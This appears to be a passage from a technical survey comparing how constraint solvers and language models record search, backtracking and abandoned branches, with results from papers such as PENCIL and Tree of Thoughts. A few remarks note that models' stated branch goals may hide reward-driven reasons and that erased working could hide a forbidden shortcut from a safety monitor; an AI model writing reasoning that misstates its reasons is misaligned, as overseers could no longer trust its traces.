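The second construction is for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest paths from a starting node to all the others. The algorithm keeps a table of the shortest distance found so far to each node, moves to the unvisited node with the smallest distance, and updates the table for that node's neighbours. Like best-first search, it jumps between branches. The network writes one entry for each node after the first, and each entry contains the whole table but no parent pointer. A reader can still find a node's parent by comparing successive tables,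 since the parent is the node the algorithm was visiting when the child's distance last fell.

These traces are faithful in all three senses. A reader can recover the state of the search from them, each entry follows from earlier ones by the rules of the algorithm, and the network computes the next entry from the trace alone. So an append-only sequence can faithfully represent a search that branches and jumps. But the entries are lists of numbers rather than words. For a graph of n nodes, a depth-first entry has 6n + 3 numbers, or 603 for a hundred nodes. The networks also use a simplified form of attention that picks out exactly one earlier entry, whereas ordinary transformers blend many.

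*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) gives an earlier construction that is closer to text, in which a transformer of fixed size decides whether a graph is a tree by writing a depth-first traversal as a plain sequence of nodes. But training may not find such a solution even where one exists. In an experiment in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), transformers had to predict the next node of a depth-first search from the graph and the nodes visited so far, and larger models did not learn this more easily than smaller ones.

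### Keeping the tree outside the text

A separate program can keep track of the tree instead, as in the best-first baseline above. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. It was tested on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and rated each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the five most promising positions at each level. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, compared with 4% using ordinary chain of thought. In a depth-first version, the program returns to the parent position when a rating falls below a threshold.

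The program uses the ratings to decide which branches to keep, so changing enough of them would change which branches survive. But when an ordinary reasoning trace contains a remark like "this looks hopeless", nothing guarantees that the remark affects what comes next.

The program's log records the tree exactly but contains less information about GPT-4's reasons, since GPT-4 may answer "impossible" after a short calculation or because the numbers seem too small. Because GPT-4 sees only one path at a time, it cannot use a failure in one branch to guide its choices in another.

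### Forking into parallel threads

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a model to branch its own text. At any point the model can write a "spawn" command with a message for each new thread. The threads run at the same time, and each receives only its own message. A thread ends with a "join" command, which returns a message to the parent. In tests on Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, threads that found a solution returned the steps that led to it, and threads that failed returned no steps. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per thread, this model solved 83.4% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for a model that wrote its search in a single line under the same limit.

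A fork makes the return point explicit, because all its threads start from the same place. It also guarantees that the threads did not influence one another while they ran. If the puzzle's search forks into U = 1 and U = 2, the failures under U = 1 cannot have affected the search under U = 2. In a single line, the attempt with U = 2 comes after those failures, and the reader cannot tell whether the model used them. But because the forked threads are isolated, the second runs into the same two dead ends as the first.

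The parent's text contains the fork and the returned messages but still omits the failed attempts, so recovering the whole search tree requires saving the text of every thread.

In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied forking to a wider range of mathematics problems. Their model writes a numbered outline and then a thread for each item, and the full text of every thread goes back into the main line. For the first training examples, they had GPT-5 convert 959 serial traces from Qwen3-8B into this format. They call the result "post-hoc decomposition", because GPT-5 found the forks in text written without any. After further training, partly on its own correct traces, the model almost matched the accuracy of the original Qwen3-8B and was up to 1.53 times as fast. When the trained model runs, its threads are separate, so its forks describe the actual computation, unlike those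 GPT-5 added. But the format allows only one level of forking, and any trial and error inside a thread is again unmarked prose.

Threads can also exchange information while they run. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) numbered the threads and let them send messages to each other. Their Sudoku system gives each cell its own thread, which sends a message to the threads in the same row, column and block when it finds the cell's value. The messages show which thread supplied a fact and which threads received it, so a reader can trace how information moved between parts of the problem.

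They also trained a model on 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks for true-or-false values satisfying every clause in a list. A thread forks on a variable, creating one child thread for each value, and stops the other child as soon as one reports a solution. This saves time, but the record then lacks the rest of the stopped child's search. If the puzzle's search forked on X and the thread for X = 4 finished first, the thread for X = 1 would break off midway, and the record wouldn't show that X = 1 has no solution.

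*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each branch as a subtask or a trial. A subtask is a part of the problem that the answer depends on, and a trial is one of several competing attempts. The label tells a reader how much a failure matters, because a plan needs every subtask but can continue after a failed trial. Zhang and colleagues classified the steps that could run in parallel in nine models' reasoning on 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Most of these steps were trials in every model's reasoning, from 50.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.1% for GPT-5.5, although the researchers had only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning.

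Each branch in this format also has a stated goal, but that goal may not be the reason the model opened the branch. The model learned to write these goals from examples in which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had supplied the goals for the trials. In the paper's Game of 24 example, one trial's goal already includes the calculation and the words "This works", even though the goal is supposed to come before the attempt.

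Training gives the model another reason to branch, because the reward for a correct answer includes a bonus that grows with the share of text in trials or subtasks. When Zhang and colleagues raised the bonus for trials from 0.025 to 0.1, the share of answers with at least one fork rose from 77.3% to 98.8%. A model trained this way may open a branch partly because branching was rewarded, and the stated goal would not include that reason.

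Forking on U in the puzzle is pointless. If a model did so anyway, a well-marked record would show the fork, both threads and all their dead ends. It would not show whether the model chose U because U came next in a fixed order, because the model had learned to fork often, or because it had misread the constraints.

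## Writing constraint propagation as a sequence

A search also involves constraint propagation, which does not branch. The solver could often delete several values in any order, but a text has to list the deletions in one order, and the reader needs to know whether that order means anything.

### A propagation algorithm step by step

AC-3, which Mackworth published in 1977, is a well-known algorithm for enforcing arc consistency. It keeps a list of checks, each of which compares one variable with another that shares a constraint with it. Apt, in *The Role of Commutativity in Constraint Propagation Algorithms*, derives it from a more general algorithm. It works like this:

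1. Take any check off the list, say the check of V against W.
2. Delete every value of V that has no permitted partner among the values of W.
3. If V lost a value, find the other variables that share a constraint with V, leaving out W, and add a check of each one against V.
4. Stop if the list is empty. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Step 3 leaves out W because the deleted values had no partners in W, so no value of W can have relied on them.

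AC-3 starts with every possible check on its list. After an assignment, a solver can start with only the checks against the variable that changed, because the previous round of propagation settled the others. Schulte and Stuckey describe an incremental method of this kind in *Efficient Constraint Propagation Engines*. In the puzzle, setting X to 1 puts three checks on the list.

| Check | Deletes | Adds to the list |
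|---|---|---|
| P against X | 1 from P | Q against P, R against P |
| Q against X | 1 from Q | P against Q, R against Q |
| R against X | 1 from R | P against R, Q against R |
| the six added checks | nothing | nothing |

The solver makes nine checks and three deletions. A trace that lists only the deletions leaves out two thirds of the checks.

### Why every order gives the same result

AC-3 does not fix which check comes next. The solver can delete 1 from P, Q and R in any of six orders, and each time all three variables end up with 2 and 3. Apt's *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* contains a general theorem about when this happens. Treat each check as a rule f that takes the current domains D and returns new domains f(D), and let D ⊆ D′ mean that each variable's domain in D is contained in its domain in D′. Every order leads to the same final domains under three conditions:

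- Rules only delete values: f(D) ⊆ D.
- Rules are monotone: if D ⊆ D′, then f(D) ⊆ f(D′).
- The schedule is fair, which means that the solver never neglects a rule for good.

Ferrand, Lesaint and Tessier (2000), in *Value Withdrawal Explanation in CSP*, give a short proof that, for finite domains, the solver ends at F, the largest domains that no rule changes. The starting domains contain F. If the current domains D contain F, then monotonicity gives f(F) ⊆ f(D) for any rule f, and since f(F) = F, the new domains contain F. So the solver never deletes a value that belongs to F. Because the domains are finite, the deletions eventually stop. By fairness, every rule then gets another turn and changes nothing, so no rule changes the final domains. F is the largest such set, so it contains the final domains. Each contains the other, so they are equal.

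The result can fail without monotonicity. Suppose one rule deletes 3 from P if Q can still be 3, and another deletes 3 from Q if P can still be 3. Both rules only delete values, but whichever runs first stops the other from applying, so the order determines which variable keeps the 3. The result also depends on fairness, since a solver that never checked R against X would leave 1 in R's domain.

The theorem can save work in proofs about propagation. Apt discusses a small crossword, with eight words to fill in from a list of fifteen, that AC-3 solves without search. To prove this, Apt gives a single order of twenty checks that leads to the solution, and the theorem extends the result to all other orders. The order can still affect how long propagation takes, and Schulte and Stuckey study the choice of the next rule purely as a matter of efficiency.

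### When the order shows in the record

The order of checks becomes visible when propagation fails. Suppose the solver has set X to 1, U to 1 and P to 2. Checking Q and R against P leaves each with only the value 3. Propagation then fails in either order, but the record ends with "Q has no values" if the solver next checks Q against R, and with "R has no values" if it checks R against Q. The GenTra4CP version of this dead end contains neither statement, because there the solver rejects the constraint Q ≠ R before it empties a domain.

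This does not contradict the theorem, because if the solver carried on, X, P, Q and R would all lose every value whatever the order of propagation. But Ferrand and colleagues note that solvers can save time by stopping at the first empty domain, which already proves that there is no solution. In *Schedulers for Rule-Based Constraint Programming*, Apt and Brand treat all states with an empty domain as one failed state, so the outcome again does not depend on the order.

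A comparison of a language model's text with a solver's log should allow for different orders of checking. The two may name different variables as having no possible values left, but both then imply that the puzzle, as filled in so far, has no solution.

### Recording the reasons for each deletion

A plain list of deletions can also suggest dependencies that do not exist. A reader of "P cannot be 1, Q cannot be 1" might think that the second deletion follows from the first, although both follow from X = 1. *Towards declarative diagnosis of constraint programs over finite domains* (Ferrand, Lesaint and Tessier, 2003) avoids this by attaching reasons to each deletion. Its rules have the form h ← B, which means that the value h can be deleted once all the values in B have been deleted. For example, P can be 1 only if X can take a value other than 1. The only such value is 4, so 1 can be deleted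 from P once 4 has been deleted from X.

The next table gives the reasons for the dead end at P = 2, in the version where R runs out of values. The solver's choices appear in it as deletions that need no further reason, much as *Value withdrawal explanations* includes choices among the operations that reduce domains.

| Deletion | Earlier deletions it needs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from X | none | the choice X = 1 |
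| 1 from P | 4 from X | P ≠ X |
| 1 from Q | 4 from X | Q ≠ X |
| 1 from R | 4 from X | R ≠ X |
| 3 from P | none | the choice P = 2 |
| 2 from Q | 1 and 3 from P | P ≠ Q |
| 2 from R | 1 and 3 from P | P ≠ R |
| 3 from R | 1 and 2 from Q | Q ≠ R |

The middle column shows which parts of the rows' order matter. The three deletions of 1 do not depend on one another, so they can come in any order. The last row must come after the deletion of 2 from Q. The choice U = 1 appears nowhere, so the failure does not depend on it.

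Ferrand and colleagues represent these reasons as a tree, with the deleted value at the root and the reasons for its deletion below it. A solver can build the trees as it runs. Each time it deletes a value, it joins the trees of the earlier deletions that led to this one. A sequential text can convey the same structure if it gives the reasons for each step.

### Stronger rules leave less search to record

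So far the solver has checked variables in pairs. Suppose a single "all-different" rule replaces the three constraints between P, Q and R, and keeps a value only if it belongs to some assignment of different values to all three variables. Apt calls this hyper-arc consistency, and Schulte and Stuckey call it domain consistency. Once X is 1, only 2 and 3 remain for the three variables, so no such assignment exists and the solver rejects X = 1 at once. The search then moves to X = 4, U = 1, P = 1 and Q = 2, which leaves 3 for R.

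If the rule also covers X, the solver deletes 1 from X before the first choice. That leaves only 4, so the solver doesn't need to try X = 1.

| What the solver checks together | Assignments tried | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| pairs of variables | 11 | 4 |
| P, Q and R | 5 | 1 |
| X, P, Q and R | 3 | 0 |

Stronger rules often take longer to run, so a solver's designers have to weigh the cost of each check against the search it saves.

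They also change what counts as a complete record. For the last solver in the table, "X cannot be 1" covers everything that happened to that value, apart from the rule's internal workings. The sentence is also true for the pairwise solver, but a trace containing only that sentence would omit most of the search, including seven assignments and four dead ends.

A language model's rules are unknown, so a reader who finds "X cannot be 1" in its trace cannot tell which case applies.

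### Explanations for human readers

Some researchers ignore how the solver reached its solution, including which propagation rules it used, and look for the sequence of steps that a person would find easiest to follow. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) developed this approach for logic grid puzzles, in which the player matches, say, diners with sauces and types of pasta. Each step derives one or more new facts from known facts and constraints. A cost function estimates how hard each step is for a person, and the algorithm uses it to look for an easy next step.

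Some steps are still hard, and the system can break these down with a proof by contradiction. It assumes that the new fact is false and explains in smaller steps why this is impossible. To explain "X cannot be 1", it could assume X = 1, delete 1 from P, Q and R, and point out that three variables cannot share two values. The system adds this proof to help the reader. It looks like a failed branch of a search, but the solver may never have tried X = 1, so the words "suppose X is 1" in a trace are weak evidence that it did.

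The best explanation also depends on the reader. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, show two ways to explain why a Sudoku cell must be 6. The first uses four filled cells and three rules. The second uses one rule and eight filled cells, which are in the same group of nine as the empty cell and contain the other eight digits. The second uses more items in total, but they consider it easier to understand. They propose learning people's preferences by asking them to choose between two explanations at a time.

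### Turning a solver's proof into readable steps

Finding simple steps from scratch takes a lot of computation. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the proof that some solvers produce when they conclude that a problem has no solution. They produce this proof so that another program can check their answer.

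To convert one kind of record into the other, they define an abstract proof as a sequence of pairs

(R₁, C₁), (R₂, C₂), …, (Rₙ, Cₙ),

where Cᵢ is what step i derives and Rᵢ is the set of reasons for it. The proof is valid if every Cᵢ follows logically from Rᵢ, and every reason is either one of the problem's constraints or something that an earlier step derived. It proves that a problem has no solution if the last step derives a contradiction. The definition covers both solver proofs and step-wise explanations. Steps in a solver's proof may derive complicated statements about several variables, and may mention auxiliary variables that the user never sees. In a step-wise explanation, each step derives only simple facts about single variables, and its reasons are the user's own constraints and earlier facts.

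The conversion removes steps about auxiliary variables and replaces the solver's internal constraints with the user's. It then works backward from the contradiction, discarding any step that no later step uses. Next it removes the remaining steps that derive statements about several variables. Whenever it removes a step that a later step uses, it adds the removed step's reasons to the later step's, so the proof stays valid. Finally, it merges steps that have the same reasons.

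Applying this to the puzzle's pairwise search would remove every dead end. Suppose the solver's proof records what each dead end under X = 1 rules out. The first shows that X = 1 and P = 2 cannot both hold, and the second shows the same for X = 1 and P = 3. The third and fourth, with U = 2, repeat these two statements. Because X = 1 leaves P with only 2 and 3, one copy of each statement is enough to prove that X cannot be 1, so trimming discards the duplicates. The two remaining statements concern both X and P, so the method removes them as well and adds their reasons to the final step. Each removal keeps the proof valid, and the result is a single step in which the six constraints between X, P, Q and R imply that X cannot be 1.

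The method can also shorten the list of reasons for each step. Local minimization drops any of the solver's stated reasons that the step does not need. Global minimization can choose new reasons from all the user's constraints and all the facts derived so far.

Bleukx and colleagues show the effect on a small scheduling problem. Tasks a and c share one machine and take 3 and 4 units of time, while b and d share another and take 4 and 5. Task a must finish before b starts, and c before d. Every task must start between time 0 and time 6. The solver's proof that this is impossible has fourteen lines. Conversion reduces it to five, and trimming with global minimization to three:

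1. Task b starts by 6 and has to wait for a, so a starts by 3.
2. Task c is too long to finish before a starts, so it runs after a and starts at 3 or later.
3. Task d has to wait for c, so it starts at 7 or later, which is not allowed.

The solver also derived from the second machine that d must start by time 1, and it used this in its last line to reach the contradiction. The three-line version omits the fact that b and d share a machine, so it is a different proof rather than a summary of the solver's.

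Bleukx and colleagues ran their main tests on 100 Sudokus containing a mistake, 100 scheduling problems with impossible deadlines, and 102 example models to which they had added errors. Trimming alone removed about 63% of the derived statements from the Sudoku proofs and 66% from the scheduling proofs. Each cell below gives the average number of steps in the explanation, followed by the average number of user constraints in its hardest step.

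| Method | Sudoku | Scheduling | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | 85.9, 7.5 | 24.3, 2.7 | 11.5, 3.5 |
| Trimming, then global minimization | 62.6, 3.4 | 2.2, 1.0 | 8.6, 2.0 |
| Earlier method, without solver proofs | 37.2, 1.2 | 2.1, 1.0 | 7.3, 1.4 |

On the Sudoku and scheduling problems, trimming alone was about 100 times as fast as the earlier method, but its explanations were the most complicated. Even the slowest version of the new approach was at least ten times as fast. The earlier method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 faulty models, so the last column covers only the other 73.

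Bleukx and colleagues describe the explanations produced with global minimization as similar in quality to those of the earlier method. This is true for scheduling, but the Sudoku explanations were about two thirds longer on average. Their hardest steps were also harder on average, mainly because of outliers, since more than half of the explanations never needed more than one constraint in a step. The researchers infer that some facts are easier to explain than the ones in the solver's proof. Global minimization can find better reasons for a fact, but it still explains the facts that the solver derived, in the solver's order, so the explanation keeps some of the solver's history.

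### Proof and history

A proof shows that a conclusion is right, while a history records how it was reached. In an example from Ferrand and colleagues, three variables, each 0, 1 or 2, must satisfy x < y, y < z and z < x. They give three valid proofs that x cannot be 0, but one cannot be a history because it corresponds to no run of the solver. This can happen when a proof is circular. For example, x loses 0 because no z is smaller than 0, y then loses 1 because x has lost 0, and x loses 0 again because y has lost 1 and 2. Each step is valid, but a solver cannot delete the same value twice. Still, Ferrand and colleagues prove that a valid proof for deleting a value exists exactly when propagation will delete it.

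For some purposes, such as finding a faulty constraint, the proof is more useful than the history. In their later paper, Ferrand and colleagues describe a user scheduling talks between three colleagues who enters one constraint the wrong way round. The solver finds no solution and deletes a time that the user knows should be possible. The user goes through the tree of reasons for that deletion and finds the faulty constraint after answering three questions about whether particular values should have been allowed. The researchers worked this example out on paper because they had not yet built the tool. They point out that full traces are often too long to search for such an error. Placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another produced 3,416 events, and a four-by-four magic square produced 49,776. A developer studying the solver's speed would still need those events.

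In a language model's trace, "X cannot be 1" is a claim about the puzzle, and a reader can check it against the constraints. "I tried P = 2 and got stuck" is also a claim about what the model did. The constraints can confirm that P = 2 fails when X is 1, but not that the model tried it, because P = 2 would fail either way.

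## What happens to abandoned branches

After P = 2 fails in the puzzle, the solver needs the domains it had before it tried that value. Schulte (1999), in *Comparing Trailing and Copying for Constraint Programming*, describes three ways of getting them back:

- Copying: the solver saves a full copy of a state before changing it.
- Trailing: the solver logs the old value of whatever it changes, and backtracks by undoing the log as far as a mark that it made at the choice point.
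- Recomputation: the solver stores only the choices that led to a state, and repeats the work from the start.

Trying P = 2 changes the domains of P, Q and R, so the solver adds three entries to its log (called the trail), each with the old domain {2, 3}. If propagation then shrinks R's domain again, a solver that uses the standard time-stamping technique adds no new entry, because it needs only the old domain to undo both changes. The trail therefore doesn't record every change in the branch, and the solver no longer needs the entries once it has used them to undo the changes.

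Each method has a drawback. When Schulte's system used copying alone to find a knight's tour of an 18-by-18 chessboard, it needed about 120 megabytes and spent two thirds of its time copying states and managing memory. Schulte calculated that on the largest problems a trail could need almost a hundred times less memory than copying. Recomputation alone uses very little memory but takes about n/2 times as many steps on a full binary tree of depth n. Copying does keep several nodes ready to explore at once, which a search that jumps between branches needs.

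To backtrack, a language model writing ordinary text can use only something like recomputation. It has to work out from its earlier choices which values are possible again, while the whole failed branch is still in its input.

### Learning from a failure

A solver that only restores the earlier state will repeat its mistakes. *Hybrid Algorithms for the Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Prosser, 1993) explains that ordinary backtracking is based on the assumption that the most recently assigned variable caused the failure. If that variable played no part, the solver repeats the same actions with the same results, which researchers call thrashing. Steps 5 to 7 of the puzzle's search are an example.

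To avoid this, the solver needs a record of what each failure depended on. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that attaches a justification to every fact it deduces, naming the earlier facts and the rule it used. Users can read the justifications to see how the rules apply to a problem. The program uses them to determine which facts hold under its current hypotheses. After a failure, it also uses them to reduce the search, which Stallman and Sussman call dependency-directed backtracking.

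Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) developed a more general way of representing beliefs and what they depend on. *An Assumption Based TMS* describes such a system as a cache that keeps the problem solver from repeating inferences it has already made or running into contradictions it has already found.

Prosser's own algorithm, conflict-directed backjumping, keeps a conflict set for each variable, containing the earlier variables that ruled out some of its values. When a variable has no values left, the solver jumps back to the most recent variable in its conflict set. It also passes the rest of the set to that variable, so the solver can jump again if that variable runs out of values. The older backjumping algorithm does not pass the set on, so after one jump it goes back one step at a time.

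In *Dynamic Backtracking*, Ginsberg records slightly more detail, using "eliminating explanations". Each is a pair (v, S), where v is a value that a variable cannot take and S is the set of variables whose current values rule it out. In the puzzle, P has three of them after X = 1 and U = 1.

| Value of P | Why it is impossible | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P must differ from X | (1, {X}) |
| 2 | Q and R cannot be 1 because X is, so both need 3 | (2, {X}) |
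| 3 | Q and R cannot be 1 because X is, so both need 2 | (3, {X}) |

U appears in none of the explanations, so changing it cannot help. The solver jumps past U to X and records (1, ∅), which means X cannot be 1 whatever values the other variables have. It then sets X to 4, U to 1, P to 1 and Q to 2, and propagation gives R = 3. The whole search takes eight assignments with two dead ends.

Learning nogoods and jumping back save different work. Suppose the solver stores two nogoods, "not X = 1 with P = 2" and "not X = 1 with P = 3", but still returns to the most recent choice point. It will try U = 2, and the nogoods will then rule out both remaining values of P at once. The solver avoids two assignments but still makes the pointless change to U.

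| What the solver does after a failure | Assignments tried | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| returns to the most recent choice point | 11 | 4 |
| does the same, but stores nogoods | 9 | 3 |
| jumps back to a variable that contributed | 8 | 2 |
| jumps back and keeps U = 1 | 7 | 2 |

The last row shows Ginsberg's dynamic backtracking. His example is a map of the United States on which neighbouring states need different colours. A solver colours the states along the Mississippi, then some western states ending with Arizona, then all the eastern ones. When it returns to the West, it gets stuck because of the colour it gave Arizona or a state before it. Jumping back to Arizona erases the colours of the eastern states, although they had nothing to do with the failure. Dynamic backtracking changes Arizona's colour without erasing theirs.

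In the puzzle, this method withdraws X = 1 but keeps U = 1. The search has never been in that state before, because it chose U after X. A record that describes backtracking by naming an earlier node, as parent pointers do, cannot describe this move. A record of this move has to list what the solver withdrew and what it kept, as GenTra4CP's "remove" and "restore" events can.

Solvers also delete some of what they record. Ginsberg points out that if a solver keeps every nogood, the number of nogoods can grow in proportion to the running time, which is typically exponential in the size of the problem. Dynamic backtracking deletes an explanation as soon as one of the variables it depends on changes. When X stops being 1, all three explanations for P are deleted, but "X cannot be 1" remains because it depends on no other variable.

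How much these techniques help depends on how strong the solver's propagation is. Prosser compared nine algorithms on 450 versions of the zebra puzzle, a logic puzzle about the residents of five houses. The best by far combined conflict-directed backjumping with forward checking, a limited form of propagation. But *Backtracking Search Algorithms*, a handbook chapter, notes that increased propagation and backjumping can work against each other. The small puzzle is an extreme case, because an all-different rule covering X, P, Q and R leaves no dead ends to learn from. Still, *Conflict-Directed Backjumping Revisited* reports that backjumping can make even a solver with strong propagation orders of magnitude faster.

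### What a record of abandonment should state

A written account of the failure under X = 1 could read: "Suppose X is 1. Then P must be 2 or 3, and either choice leaves only one value for both Q and R, whatever U is. So X is not 1. I withdraw X = 1 and everything that followed from it, and keep U = 1." This states what the writer assumed, why it failed, and what they withdrew and kept.

If the trace omits the reason a branch failed, a reader cannot check the failure or see that U was irrelevant. If it does not withdraw the earlier statement "P cannot be 1", that statement still seems to be in force, although P is 1 in the solution the search finds. And if it never says that X cannot be 1, the search could try that value again.

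A reasoning trace can abandon a branch with a remark such as "Wait, that's wrong" and give no reason. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which scores the reasoning of language models, counts such remarks as backtracking. It separately counts ruling out an alternative, which requires a reason based on evidence. A trace can therefore score highly for backtracking without explaining what went wrong.

Someone checking the validity of a trace also needs to know which steps the model has withdrawn. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests treating reasoning as a graph in which the model adds and deletes steps, and judging only the steps that remain. A mistake that the model later withdraws then does not count against the final argument. But models often do not specify which earlier steps they are withdrawing when they correct themselves in prose, so whoever builds the graph has to guess.

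A model may return to a branch even after clearly rejecting it. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks these returns. When the model had been right to reject the branch, returning to it rarely led to the final answer on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (1.1% of cases), or the Game of 24 (0.5%), but did so more often on the planning problems of PlanBench (14.9%). When the rejection had been a mistake, the return led to the final answer in 33.4% of cases on ZebraLogic but only 2.0% on the Game of 24. Some returns therefore repair an error that the text never openly corrects.

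In 47% of the returns on the Game of 24, the rejected option was the last one the model had open. A solver would then go further back or conclude that there is no solution. A model can instead continue as if it had not rejected the option, so a reader who took the rejection as final would draw the wrong search tree.

### Failed branches that stay in the text

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues studied whether failed branches make a model's answers worse. They collected traces from ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions, with 16 traces per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to failed or abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of a trace's steps marked this way.

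Hard questions lead to more failed attempts and more wrong answers, so the researchers compared each trace only with others for the same question. In all ten models and both subjects, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct. The fraction predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the trace or the share of text spent checking earlier work. The position of the first failure in the trace made little or no difference.

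This correlation could arise because failed branches mislead the model, or because a model that has already misunderstood a question abandons more branches. Feng and colleagues first tried to separate these explanations by generating 64 answers to each of 30 new competition problems and choosing the answer with the lowest failed-step fraction for each problem. This raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. They regard the result as causal evidence, but the evidence is weak, because the method would work just as well if failed branches were only a result of the model's misunderstanding.

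Their second experiment changed the text itself. They cut off 80 incorrect mathematics traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, just after a failed branch. For each trace, the model then wrote eight continuations with the branch intact, eight with it removed, and eight with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

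| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 percentage points. So text that a model has abandoned can still affect what it writes next.

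The size of the effect is harder to generalize. Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, so the branches they removed were probably more harmful than average. They did not test whether failed branches help in successful traces, where a branch may have ruled something out, as *When Does In-Context Search Help?* suggests. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may handle failed branches better.

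Summarizing a failed branch was never better than removing it, even though the summaries resemble nogoods and knowing that a branch fails should save a solver work. For DeepSeek R1, the difference was within the margin of error, but for GPT-oss, summarizing the first failed branch gave almost none of the benefit of removing it. One possible reason is that a summary can describe an attempt without identifying the assumption that made it fail. Another is that merely mentioning the attempt draws the model back to it.

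### Erasing finished branches

PENCIL, the system by Yang and colleagues, routinely removes such text. The model writes one marker when it begins a branch, a second between the working and the result, and a third after the result. The third marker triggers deletion of the working and all three markers. In the puzzle, the model could open a branch for P = 2, write that Q and R both need 3, and give the result "no solution". Only the text from before the branch and "no solution" would then remain. Branches can also be nested.

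Yang and colleagues trained small models on the logs of search programs, with and without this rule. One task was Einstein's puzzle, also called the zebra puzzle. Every model could read at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

| Size of Einstein's puzzle | Accuracy without erasing | Accuracy with erasing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 × 4 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 25% | 97% |

On 3-SAT problems with ten variables, the model that erased got 100% right, while the model that didn't erase got 50%, no better than guessing whether a solution exists.

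These results mainly show that erasing saves space. It cut the longest text for the 5 × 5 puzzle from 151,192 tokens, far more than the model could read, to 3,335. In a further experiment on small logic problems, Yang and colleagues removed the length limit. The model that erased still learned with less computation, but shorter texts also take less computation to process, so this does not show that failed branches had misled the other model.

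PENCIL also keeps less than a good solver does. If the result of a branch is just "no solution", the remaining text shows that X = 1 with U = 1 fails but not that U was irrelevant, so the model has to try U = 2 as well. But the rule allows the result to be any text, so a model could learn to write "no solution, because X is 1" and skip the other values of U.

Other systems use different rules for what to delete. *Free()* (2026) has a model read a chain of thought and mark paragraphs for deletion, including corrected errors and lines of reasoning that later ones replaced. Its prompt includes no instruction to record what the deleted paragraphs established. *HeteroReason* (2026) backtracks when neither a small model nor a larger one can produce a high-scoring step. It looks for a high-scoring step among the last few, deletes everything after it, and writes a new continuation. This resembles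 backjumping, but the score is only a hint about where the reasoning was still sound, whereas a conflict set identifies what the failure depended on. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* keeps PENCIL's markers and uses the separate memory to hold information that the model may need again.

Models do not always benefit from being able to undo their work. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models solved spatial puzzles one move at a time. When allowed to take moves back, GPT-oss 120B finished more puzzles, but its accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the models that backtracked most tended to be the least accurate. *Draw2Think* (2026) lets a model construct geometric figures and delete parts of them. On 86 problems where the model had originally deleted something, accuracy went from 93.0% to 94.2% without the delete action, a difference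 of one problem, and the model needed fewer steps. Many of the deletions had only tidied the figure. These results do not contradict those of Feng and colleagues, because the models undid moves or drawings rather than their own text. They suggest that a model needs to learn when going back is worthwhile, which PENCIL's models learned from the logs of search programs.

### What erasing does to the record

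Yang and colleagues define what a system can safely erase. A state function s shortens a text x to s(x) under three conditions: the next token after s(x) is the same as after x; if two texts have the same shortened form, they still do after the same text is appended to both; and shortening a second time changes nothing. The shortened text therefore determines everything the model will write from that point on. They also prove that if a computation takes T steps and needs S units of memory, a suitable transformer with PENCIL's rule can carry it out by writing a number of tokens proportional to T while never holding more than a number proportional to S at once.

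This is almost the opposite of Deransart's condition for a faithful trace. Reconstructing a search requires different histories to leave different records, but a state function saves space by giving many histories the same form. For example, once the solver has established that X is not 1, its next moves no longer depend on how it ruled out 1, so a text that contains only what the next step needs will omit that history.

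Erasing also makes the record more reliable in one respect. In an ordinary trace, an idea can still influence later tokens after the model writes that it is dropping the idea. In PENCIL, the model writes the result of a branch while it can still see the intermediate steps, but the system then deletes those steps and recomputes the cached values for the result without them. The failed branch can then affect the model only through the words of the result, which the reader can see.

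The system can still save a copy of the working before deleting it. Yang and colleagues produce such complete texts, including the markers, to train their models. From this copy, a developer could count the dead ends, and a safety monitor could see that the model had considered a forbidden shortcut. The markers would also show which earlier text the model could still read at each point, which a trace containing only the surviving text cannot show.

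## How long a complete record becomes

The puzzle's solution has five values. A person can rule out X = 1 in one sentence by counting, while the depth-first search made seven assignments before it gave up that value. On larger problems, the solution, the proof and the history of the search can differ enormously in length.

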